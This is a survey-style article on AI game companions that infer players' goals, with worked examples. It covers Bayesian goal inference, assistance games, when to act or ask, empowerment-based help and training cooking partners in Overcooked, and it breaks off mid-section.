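# Video game companions as testbeds for AI that infers what a player wants and helps

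## What a game companion has to work out, and why games are used to study it

A video game companion is an AI-controlled character or program that plays alongside a person, on their side, or advises them. Game studios have mostly written the behaviour of these characters by hand. For some thirty years, researchers have worked on the harder task of building companions that work out what a player is trying to achieve from the player's actions or words (goal inference) and then help with it. Some researchers want to make better games, while others use games as a testbed for assistants in general, because they think a program that can help a stranger build a house out of blocks has some of the abilities it would need to help a programmer finish a piece of code.

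A player in Minecraft, a game in which people build with cubic blocks, marks out a rectangle on the ground while a companion stands by. The rectangle looks like the foundation of a house. If it is, the companion can dig out the inside and save the player a lot of clicking. If the player is planning a garden wall, digging leaves a hole that somebody has to fill. The companion can dig, wait for the next few blocks to make the plan clearer, or interrupt the player to ask. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion that digs. This was a sound choice in its version of Minecraft, because every goal was a house and digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of what the rest of the house will look like. The companion could not have asked, because it could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

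### Three problems under one name

Research on "human-AI collaboration" in games covers at least three problems, which differ in what the companion lacks at the start.

In cooking games, the companion already knows the goal. In the experiment in *CooT* (2025), a paper on training AI partners for a kitchen game, participants read beforehand that three onions go into a pot, that the soup is ready when a timer reaches 20, and that they should serve as many orders as they could before the level ended. The score was shown in the corner of the screen. The companion still has to work out who fetches onions, who carries dishes, and who gives way, since two cooks cannot stand on the same spot. Often several divisions of labour would work equally well, and the pair only has to settle on one. An arbitrary arrangement like this, which succeeds only if both partners follow it, is called a convention.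 The usual testbed is Overcooked-AI, a simplified research version of the commercial game *Overcooked*.

In building games, only the player knows the plan, and the companion has to infer it from the player's moves. Laidlaw and colleagues use a grid of just 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, yet it allows more than 10^400 possible goals, so no program can check them one at a time. The formal model of this situation is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward but only the person knows at the start what it depends on.

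Players of commercial games may want challenge, company or a look around at least as much as a finished task, which is a further difficulty for products such as PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. In *What Can I Do for You*, Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026) gave 24 people a virtual-reality puzzle in which they pushed coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Each person played it alone, with a companion that carried out spoken commands, with one that discussed strategy and then shared the pushing, and with one that did everything. Average workload, which players rated from 0 to 20, fell from 7.2 alone to 3.7 when the companion did everything, but the questionnaire score for player experience also fell, from 5.5 to 2.6. That score was highest with spoken commands (6.2) and discussion (5.9), though the advantage of these two modes over solo play was less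 clear than their advantage over full automation. Eleven people liked the discussion mode best, ten preferred commands and three preferred playing alone. Nobody chose the companion that did everything, a mode one player described as "more like an experience or guidance than a game".

The automatic mode removed the conversation along with the work, so the experiment does not show which loss the players minded. They also did not value every kind of effort. One would gladly have handed over the repetitive daily tasks in *Genshin Impact*, an online role-playing game.

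Still, a good result on one of these problems can be a bad result on another. Laidlaw and colleagues give a reward of +1 for every correct block and −1 for every wrong one, whoever places it. By that measure, a companion that guesses the whole house and builds it while the player watches is close to perfect. But it also closely resembles the mode that none of the virtual-reality players preferred. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found a similar problem in wider research on human-AI teams. They sorted 54 experiments by how each team worked (who depended on whom, who led, how long the team lasted) and found five distinct types, all called human-AI teams. They therefore doubted how far insights from one paper apply to another.

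### The case for games, and its gaps

Szlam, Gray and colleagues at Facebook made an early and unusually explicit case for this kind of research in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019). They wanted to study how a program can understand what a person is asking for. They considered commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa poorly suited to this research because the code is proprietary and enormous, and a failed experiment can hurt users and the brand. Minecraft has simple physics and a coarse grid, and a programmer can script walking, digging and building directly, which leaves understanding the player's intent as the hard part.

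They thought the methods of 2019 could handle an order for a tower fifteen blocks tall with a smiley on top. They were much less hopeful about the interruption "wait, stop, make every other block red", because the companion has to understand that the player does not want it to stop and that the change applies to the half-built tower. They also expected requests to cluster, so a companion that handled the common ones would be useful even if it failed on the rare ones.

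Language models have since made the wording of requests much easier to interpret. In a pilot for the virtual-reality study, a companion running on OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 46 of 48 spoken commands correctly on the first attempt, although it had only two actions to choose from, walking to a stone and pushing it. Interpreting commands does not help much when a player marks out a rectangle and says nothing.

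Games give researchers a large pool of possible participants. Minecraft alone had 91 million monthly players in October 2018. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) adds that experimenters can recruit people who already know the game. This helps because newcomers improve so fast in their first sessions that their learning can hide any other effect. But people who already play well are probably not the ones who most need help.

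A game also records every move, and a program can read each object's position from the game's data instead of interpreting camera images. But the record doesn't include why the player made a move, or much of how human partners interact. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites a finding that people outperform AI at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, because they handle the physical cards, negotiate the rules and coordinate socially.

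The score tells an experimenter how well a pair did without anyone having to judge. It counts only what the designer decided to count.

Researchers can easily repeat a game many times. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, tested companions over 1,000 simulated building sessions at a time. This ease also tempts researchers to keep using the same game, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) documents the harm in doing so. It showed that the original kitchen benchmark was not a meaningful test of playing with an unfamiliar partner, which casts doubt on every method that researchers had evaluated only there.

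Finally, mistakes in a game do little harm, and Szlam and colleagues hoped that players would find them funny. A companion that digs in the wrong place wastes a few seconds of the player's time, so its record provides little evidence of how cautious an assistant should be with a person's files or money.

### Goal inference before deep learning

The first programs that recognized people's plans compared a user's behaviour with a library of plans that experts had written by hand. Zukerman and Albrecht (2001) point out in *Predictive Statistical Models for User Modeling* that these libraries took a lot of work to build and usually could not adapt. They also note that records of real behaviour were full of interruptions and false starts, and that users often made no effort to cooperate with the system.

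*Knowledge acquisition for goal prediction in a multi-user adventure game* (Albrecht, Nicholson and Zukerman, 1998) used recorded play to train dynamic belief networks to predict players' goals. These networks link variables such as a player's action, location and quest by probabilities, and update their estimates as play goes on. They predicted goals with high accuracy despite gaps and noise in the data. The program only observed players and did not help them, so its wrong guesses did not affect anyone's game.

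In *The Restaurant Game*, Orkin and Roy (2007) gathered data on a larger scale, from thousands of people who played out scenes in an online virtual restaurant. They built a statistical model of what people in each role usually do and say, as groundwork for characters that could infer a partner's goals. In *Training Goal Recognition Online from Low-Level Inputs in an Action-Adventure Game*, Gold (2010) tried to tell whether a player was exploring, fighting or returning to town. He trained his model by telling players which goal to pursue and counting their actions. For first-time players, a model fitted to their own play did no better than one fitted to the experimenter's. Models fitted to the same people's later sessions were significantly better than those fitted to their first, so newcomers seem not to have developed a style that a companion could learn.

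Around 2010 the work turned from recognizing goals to acting on them. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, built a game in which a player and a dog hunt three ghosts through a maze. Only the player can shoot. Ghosts usually run from anyone who comes close, so the dog's job is to cut off their escape, and a dog that herds the wrong ghost is no use. The program therefore keeps a probability for each ghost being the player's current target and revises it every turn:

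new belief in ghost *i* ∝ P(move | ghost *i*) × Σⱼ P(switch from *j* to *i*) × old belief in ghost *j*

The sum on the right allows for the player changing targets; in the paper's illustration, the player sticks with a target 80% of the time and switches 20% of the time. The first factor is the likelihood of the player's latest move if ghost *i* were the target, assuming that people usually choose good moves. Suppose there are two ghosts and the program starts at 50% for each. If the player takes a step that is four times as likely for someone chasing the left ghost, the probability for that ghost rises to 80%. Before the next move, the possibility of a switch lowers it to 68%, and a second step of the same kind raises it to 89%. The dog then takes the action with the highest expected value, weighting each ghost by its probability.

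Twenty graduate students played five levels twice each, once with the program running the dog and once with a member of the research team, without knowing which was which. On the three simplest levels, they rated the program as good as the human or better more than half the time, and finished about as quickly with either. The fourth level had a path that could lead to any of the three ghosts. Because a step along it is about equally likely whichever ghost the player is after, the formula barely changes the program's beliefs. The program took several turns to identify the target, while the human expert guessed sooner. On the fifth and largest level, players took 4.3% longer with the program than with the human. The study used one small game and students from the researchers' own school, but the failure on the fourth level follows from the method and would recur wherever different goals begin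 with the same moves.

The dog chose the best action for its current beliefs and never acted in order to learn. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) describes a sidekick that considers how its actions will change what it can infer about the player. It may choose an action because how the player responds will reveal their intention, or one that hedges against having guessed wrong. Faced with the rectangle in Minecraft, such a companion might dig out a single block and see whether the player puts it back. This kind of planning requires a lot of computation, and Macindoe's doctoral thesis (2013) is about approximations that keep it tractable.

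### How later companions learn

A programmer can list three ghosts by hand but not 10^400 buildings, and most later work trains the companion instead. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action (or the probability of each possible action) for every situation the companion may meet. The reward is a number that scores what happened, such as the +1 for a correct block. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, collects reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

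This takes far more sessions than any volunteer would sit through, so the companion needs an artificial partner. One option is self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. This suits games that need no human, but a companion has to work with one, and copies of a program may develop ways of playing that no person uses. Another option is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a program to copy recorded human actions from examples that pair each situation with what the person did. But Szlam and colleagues noted that recordings of ordinary Minecraft show people playing rather than assisting, and that having people act as assistants to other people does not easily scale.

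Cloning is more useful for imitating the player than for building the companion. A human model is a program that imitates how people act, and researchers use it in place of a real player to train or test an assistant. The ghost-hunting dog relied on a simple one, the assumption that players mostly choose good moves. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs using recorded human play. If the model is poor, the companion may become very good at helping a simulated player who doesn't act like real people.

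### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to prove how an ideal companion would behave under stated assumptions, such as when a question is worth interrupting the player, but they can't use it to show that real players meet those assumptions.

Using a model of a human as the player allows thousands of runs and clean comparisons between training methods, but it only measures help to the simulated player. Tests in which a language model reads a series of actions and names the goal have a similar limit, because a correct answer shows that the model inferred the goal but not whether anyone would have benefited.

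Experiments with people can measure that benefit directly, but they tend to be short and small. The virtual-reality experiment had 24 players, who spent about half an hour in the laboratory.

Deployed products show what a studio can get to work in a game that people play by choice, but the companion's own effect is hard to determine without a comparison group.

Interviews and surveys are the most direct way to learn whether a player wanted the task done at all, rather than the challenge or the company. But respondents are often describing a companion they have used once or only imagined.

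## Theory: helping a player whose goal is hidden

An assistance game turns the scene with the player, the rectangle and the waiting companion into a problem that has a best answer. It consists of:

- a set of states *S*. A state describes the whole game at one moment: which blocks lie where, and where the two partners stand.
- two sets of actions, *A*ᴴ for the human and *A*ᴿ for the companion (R for "robot", since much of this work comes from robotics).
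- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state once both partners have moved.
- a set Θ of possible goals. The game draws one of them, θ, at the start. Only the human sees it, but both partners know how likely each goal was.
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both partners receive.
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

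The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), can depend on the goal θ, but the companion's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), can depend only on the history *h* of what has happened so far. The pair's score is its expected total discounted reward, averaged over the possible goals.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a version in which the player picks one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook, and ignores the assistant. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) let θ stand for any reward function and made the human a second decision-maker, who may choose a move to inform the robot. They also wanted the robot to serve the human's goal without adopting it. For example, a robot that watches someone reach for coffee every morning should fetch coffee for that person rather than want it for itself.

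Finding the best pair of policies means planning for both partners at once. The task is simpler if the human's policy is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues use a result that Shah and colleagues proved in 2020: finding the best companion for a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a problem with one decision-maker and some hidden information, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A person with a fixed policy is, for the companion's purposes, part of the game's machinery, like dice whose weighting depends on θ:

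P(s′, aᴴ | s, aᴿ, θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

If the companion knows the human's policy and the rules of the game, θ is the only unknown on the right-hand side. It stays the same throughout, and every move by the player gives evidence about it. The companion can therefore summarize the whole history as a probability for each goal, called its belief, and choose its actions based on that belief and the current state.

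Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the belief is also enough when both partners' policies can be chosen. But that calculation assumes that the partners can agree on a strategy beforehand, and the researchers conceded that nobody can program the human's part. Fern and colleagues proved that planning is PSPACE-complete even when the human's policy is fixed, which means that no fast general method is known.

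### Reading moves as evidence

Updating the belief is much easier than planning, at least for a short list of goals. It takes Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the player has done anything. The factor before it comes from the human model. To calculate it, a program works out what a sensible player would do for each goal and checks how well the actual moves fit. Researchers call this inverse planning, because ordinary planning runs from a goal to moves. The dog in the ghost-hunting game used the same rule but also allowed for players changing their minds.

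Like the dog's program, most human models assume that players usually choose good moves but sometimes make mistakes. The standard formula for such a noisily rational player is:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, θ))

Here Q is the total reward the player can expect after making move *a* and then playing well towards θ, and β sets how reliable the player is. At β = 0, every move is equally likely and the companion learns nothing. At β = 1, a move one point better than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Setting β very high amounts to assuming that the player never errs.

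In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did best when it assumed the demonstrator had an intermediate level of skill. When it assumed almost perfect behaviour, it expected the same path for many different goals, so the demonstrator could not show which goal was right.

Suppose now that the rectangle is either the start of a house or the start of a garden wall, with a prior of 0.5 for each. The player lays a block, and the human model gives that placement a probability of 0.6 if the player is building a house and 0.2 if it is a wall. The new probability of a house is

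(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second block of the same kind raises it to 0.9. Each one triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1.

### Act, ask or wait

Whether 0.75 is high enough to start digging depends on the stakes. Say that the right help saves the player four actions and the wrong help costs six, because somebody has to fill in the hole. If *p* is the probability of a house, digging saves on average

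4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

actions, which is more than nothing when *p* is above 0.6. With a gain *g* from right help and a cost *c* of wrong help, the rule is to act if p > c/(g + c). If a mistake cost 36 actions instead of six, the companion would have to be 90% sure.

This rule only compares digging with doing nothing. Suppose the companion can also ask what the player is building, and that a question uses up one of the player's actions but reveals the goal. If the answer is "a wall", the companion saves the player the same four actions by laying the next stretch of it. Asking then saves a net 4 − 1 = 3 actions, whatever the companion believed beforehand.

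| Probability of a house | Do nothing | Dig now | Ask, then help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

After the first block, digging passes the 0.6 threshold but is worth only half as much as asking a question. The two are worth the same at 0.9, and after a third block (0.96) the companion should dig without asking.

A companion that cannot ask can still wait for another block. At a probability of 0.5, waiting makes sense. If the delay has no penalty, watching one more block and then choosing is worth one action on average, against −1 for digging at once. At 0.75, waiting gains nothing, because digging is still the best choice whether the next block raises the probability to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.6, and the player meanwhile does work that the companion could have done.

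Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates how the user would answer under each meaning, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. The assistant asks the best question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

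Many other systems keep asking the question that would most reduce their uncertainty until they are confident enough. This can waste the player's time. If a companion knows that the player wants a house and is unsure only about the door's colour, asking about it would remove all the companion's uncertainty but would not change how it digs the foundation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that free information never lowers the expected result, as long as the same actions are still available and the assistant picks the best one afterwards. This is roughly because the assistant can always do what it would have done without the information. The proof does not include the player's annoyance at being interrupted, so a designer has to add that as a penalty.

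In household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, and the assistant did better while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by about six points. Without examples of other users' preferences, it only matched the always-ask policy, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

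The best choice changes again if the player can easily correct a mistake. Suppose a wrong start adds one action for the player, because they object before the hole gets deep, and the objection reveals the goal. Digging at once then saves four actions if the guess was right and three if it was wrong, so it is never worse than asking first. When users in a question-answering test could correct the answer, only the new assistant needed fewer questions and corrections in total than it did when its first answer was final. The users in both tests were language models, and the assistant looked only one question ahead.

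### Acting before the goal is clear

Like the ghost-hunting dog, Fern and colleagues' assistant weighted each goal by its probability when it scored an action:

score(a) = Σ P(goal | history) × Q(s, a, goal)

The formula assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to the information an action might reveal. It does favour actions that help with several likely goals.

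In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer goals from instructions as well as moves. They compared a rule that weights every possible goal by its inferred probability with one that picks a single goal at random, according to those probabilities, and pursues it. In a puzzle game called Doors, Keys & Gems, the quickest plan for the most likely goal sometimes made another goal unreachable, and the weighted rule kept both within reach. In a problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, the weighted rule failed and the random one sometimes helped by luck.

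Fern and colleagues derived a limit on how many mistakes a player should expect while the companion infers the goal. It applies to games in which wrong help does no harm and the player always accepts good help. If the assistant offers the help that suits the most probable set of remaining goals, every wrong offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. The expected number of wrong offers is therefore at most the entropy of the prior, which is log₂ *N* for *N* equally likely goals, or three for eight recipes. If the assistant has the wrong prior, the limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the true distribution and the assistant's prior.

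For 10^400 equally likely buildings, the limit would be about 1,330 wrong offers, even though it grows only logarithmically with the number of buildings. That is more than the 1,100 cells in the Minecraft grid, so the guarantee is useful only if the prior already rules out nearly everything a player could build.

Fern and colleagues also tried their method on 12 graduate students. In one game, the players fetched wood, food or gold through a grid of doors, and the assistant opened doors for them. It cut the number of actions by 51–55% compared with the shortest unaided route. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, a version that stepped in early saved 64%, compared with 54% for one that tended to wait until the goal was nearly certain. Stepping in early was probably less risky because the researchers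 had barred the assistant from pouring ingredients, the only step that couldn't be undone.

### Players who expect the companion to read their moves

So far the player has acted as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this does not always get the player the best help. In their example, a person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ = 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

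The incentive to behave informatively, which Fisac and colleagues also discuss in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), can make it useful to do nothing. Malik and colleagues' *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a cooking example with two recipes in which the human's best first move is to wait. Waiting doesn't advance the meal, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about which recipe the human wants.

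Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out what a robot can gain by expecting such signals. In their example, a player and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one left to place. The player goes first. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns one point, and each misplaced block loses one.

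Suppose first that the robot takes moves literally, as those of a player acting alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. Someone who wants the tall one has no reason to prefer either spot, and starts at the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is *b*, seeing a block at the side raises it only to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

With *b* = 0.2 this comes to one third, so the robot still aims for the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the player starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way the robot completes the tall shape, and a player who wanted the wide one cannot prevent this. The same happens whenever *b* is below one third.

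A player who anticipates the robot's response can do better. A player who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, so starting at the side can signal the wide shape. A robot that expects this treats a block at the side as proof and builds the wide shape, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and the player loses nothing by signalling.

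Those conditions are hard to meet. Giving every goal its own signal requires at least as many moves as goals, and the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has somewhat over 20,000 moves for its 10^400 goals. The players also have to choose very precisely. In the model, someone who wants the tall shape prefers to start on top only because a literal robot occasionally makes mistakes and is a little less likely to make one after that move. This advantage shrinks as the imagined robot becomes more reliable.

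Critics have objected that a robot which treats moves as signals goes wrong when the player didn't intend any. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still responds more to what the player does, and so gives the player more control. This holds for players who know how the robot interprets their moves. But when players act as if alone and *b* = 0.2, the literal robot scores higher in the paper's example. It averages 1.6 points because it always gets the common tall shape right. The signal-reading robot averages 1.2 because it gets every wide shape right but misreads half of the people building tall ones. It would score higher than the literal robot only if more than half of the tall-shape builders signaled on purpose. The paper has no human players, so it doesn't show how many would.

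Partners who meet often could settle on a shared code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two partners play repeatedly. The paper measures loss against the best joint policies in hindsight.

### Helping without inferring a goal

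Some help is useful for almost any goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that learns nothing about the goal until it is revealed at some later time. Until then, the assistant's best policy trades off the reward it expects against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. In Minecraft, this could mean gathering wood without altering the terrain.

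Another group of researchers drops the goal entirely and has the companion increase the player's empowerment, the influence of the player's actions on what happens later. The usual measure is the mutual information between the player's current action and a future state s⁺:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ]

The ratio measures how much knowing the player's move improves a forecast of the future. If a player is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each leads somewhere different, the value is two bits. If obstacles block the player so that all four moves lead to the same place, the value is zero, and a companion can raise it by moving an obstacle.

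In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues added an empowerment term to the assistant's reward and estimated empowerment from how widely random sequences of moves spread out. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper, the method outperformed goal-inference baselines in a gridworld (a small map of squares) and a lunar-lander game.

The estimate worked poorly in larger problems. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used a gridworld in which a simulated human walks to a goal while the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, AvE and their own method did about equally well. With more blocks, up to ten, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while their method scored significantly higher. It trains neural networks to estimate how likely a future state is with and without knowledge of the human's move, and uses the difference as the assistant's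 reward. It also measures empowerment under the human's actual behaviour, instead of the most influence the human could have.

They then trained companions for three Overcooked kitchens, with a behaviour-cloned human model as the partner. Higher scores are better:

| Companion | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
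| Reward inference | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| AvE | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random moves | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but this is little evidence against goal inference because the companion that inferred rewards was a weak baseline. It did no better than random moves in two of the kitchens, and far worse in Cramped Room. Overcooked is also an odd choice for testing help with a hidden goal, since the goal is always to serve soup.

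Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of the player's empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the player achieves, so high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the player is noisily rational, can eventually reach every state, and has a goal drawn evenly from all possible ways of valuing those states. The last assumption fits Minecraft poorly, because players mostly have goals like building a house, which are a tiny and unusual part of that range.

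Myers and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that people often want things that reduce their options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not hinder them from having one for that reason. In a game, a player who walls in a garden gives up routes across it, and a companion that maximized the player's options might keep knocking holes in the wall.

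The paper's partial answer is that its measure uses the player's actual behaviour, so it should favour states that the player tries to reach. This helps, but a player who always makes the same move in a given situation scores zero however much they achieve, because the move is already predictable from the situation. Taken literally, the measure rewards a companion for keeping players undecided. Nobody had tested the method with real people when the paper appeared.

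### When the prior or the human model is wrong

Suppose how the player lays the rectangle's blocks has nothing to do with whether they are building a house or a wall. A companion using the human model from the example still raises its probability of a house from 0.5 to 0.9 after two blocks. It calculates that digging will save the player three actions, but on average digging adds one. A wrong prior can do the same harm. If only one player in ten builds houses, the two blocks raise the true probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and digging again adds one action on average. In both cases, the companion's own calculations don't reveal the error.

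Asking the player a question would catch either error, provided the companion can act on the answer. Bayes' rule multiplies a goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the player's actions given that goal, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the player does. Fern and colleagues assumed the designer supplies the list of goals. They saw no clear way to learn the list from observation, because the data include players' moves but not their goals.

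Players may also not yet know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan and colleagues simulated people who were still learning by trial and error which of several options gave the highest reward. An assistant with the correct model of how they learned improved the results of most kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed they already knew the best option and only sometimes chose wrongly could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

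A companion can try to infer the player's biases along with the goal. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats a person's biases as a second set of hidden parameters, and its assistant gives advice instead of acting. The designer still has to specify which biases are possible and how each one changes a person's moves, and a proof can't show whether those assumptions match real players.

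## Simulation: training cooking partners that can work with strangers

In cooking games, the companion knows the goal, but working with a partner whose habits it has never seen is hard. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for playing well with such a partner without practicing together first. Much of their work on it uses Overcooked-AI, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019).

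The kitchen is a small grid with two cooks. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the square in front of it, for example to pick up an onion. Once three onions have cooked in a pot, one of the cooks has to transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, which both players receive no matter who did the work. There are five standard layouts:

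- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to different equipment, and tests whether they take the jobs that suit their positions.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around, but this is not obvious.

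### Why self-play produces poor partners

Suppose half of all cooks in Coordination Ring walk clockwise and half anticlockwise. Two cooks who walk the same way deliver 10 soups in a game, while two who walk opposite ways keep blocking each other and deliver 2. A companion that always walks clockwise averages 6 soups. A companion that gives up one delivery to watch its partner, then walks the same way, delivers 9 with everyone. Always walking clockwise would be better only if more than seven in eight partners walked clockwise too.

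In self-play, a companion still scores higher if it never watches its partner (10, against 9 if it watches), because the partner is a copy of itself that always walks clockwise. A companion from another training run, with different random starting values, may always walk anticlockwise. Researchers therefore use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, and compare the result with each agent's score alongside its own copy.

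Self-play has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show why this success may not carry over to cooperative games. An opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help the program, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players, especially if the program chose its move on the assumption that its partner would play the best one. In their example, the program picks a branch that is worth 8 if its partner plays well, but the partner errs and the pair gets 1, the worst result available.

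### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues asked whether recordings of people would produce a better companion. They collected about 16 games between human pairs for each layout, split them in half, and used behaviour cloning to make a human model from each half. They trained a companion by reinforcement learning with one model as its partner, then tested it with the other, the "proxy", which stood in for an unfamiliar person. For comparison, they also tested companions trained by self-play, companions trained in a population of agents that played with one another, and a cloned model acting as the companion.

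The self-play and population agents did very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the proxy. With the proxy, they struggled to match even the cloned model. The companion trained with a human model scored far higher and also seemed more flexible. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used both pots, whereas the self-play agents used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one.

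A further test on two layouts used planning instead of learning. A planner that had the exact proxy as its model of the partner did well, but one that used the other cloned model got stuck in loops. Both models came from the same set of recorded games, so even a fairly small error in a human model can ruin a companion that relies on it completely.

The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played all five layouts with one type of companion. Overall, the companion trained with a human model scored significantly higher than either rival. But the effect was weaker than in simulation, as it led in only three layouts and roughly tied with the better rival in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people had learned to adapt to the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, these agents always carried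 soup out by the same route, so people could learn to stay off it. The proxy used in simulation could not adapt this way because it didn't learn during a game. The cloned models also imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A cloned model plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one might help because the companion encounters more situations, whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should have had the same benefit and did not. To test the explanation, they proposed training a single agent on many different kitchens.

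### More varied partners, 2021–2023

Recording people is slow and expensive, so the next methods tried to avoid it by making the artificial partners more varied. Researchers now use these methods mostly as baselines for newer ones.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 frozen copies, a method they named Fictitious Co-Play. Agents trained separately learn different conventions, so the new agent has to adapt to a range of partners, including the early copies, which stand in for beginners.

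Including early copies of the partner agents in training greatly increased deliveries. The new agent and a human proxy delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 when training had included just the finished agents. With an untrained partner, removing the early copies cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Also varying the partners' network designs did not improve results. In an online study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play delivered more dishes than self-play, population training and a companion trained with a human model, and people preferred it to all three. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known and fixed reward, so it cannot produce a companion that infers what a player wants.

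Separate runs may also settle on the same convention, in which case a large population adds little. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore looked for conventions that clash. Earlier methods had counted two agents as different if they chose different actions, even if they only took different routes to the same jobs and would have worked together perfectly well. The new method, CoMeDi, trains agents one after another. Each new agent π tries to maximize

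J(π, π) − α × J(π, π\*) + β × J_mixed(π, π\*)

Here J is the expected score of a pair, and π\* is the earlier agent that π works with best. The first term rewards π for scoring well with a copy of itself, and the second penalizes it for scoring well with π\*.

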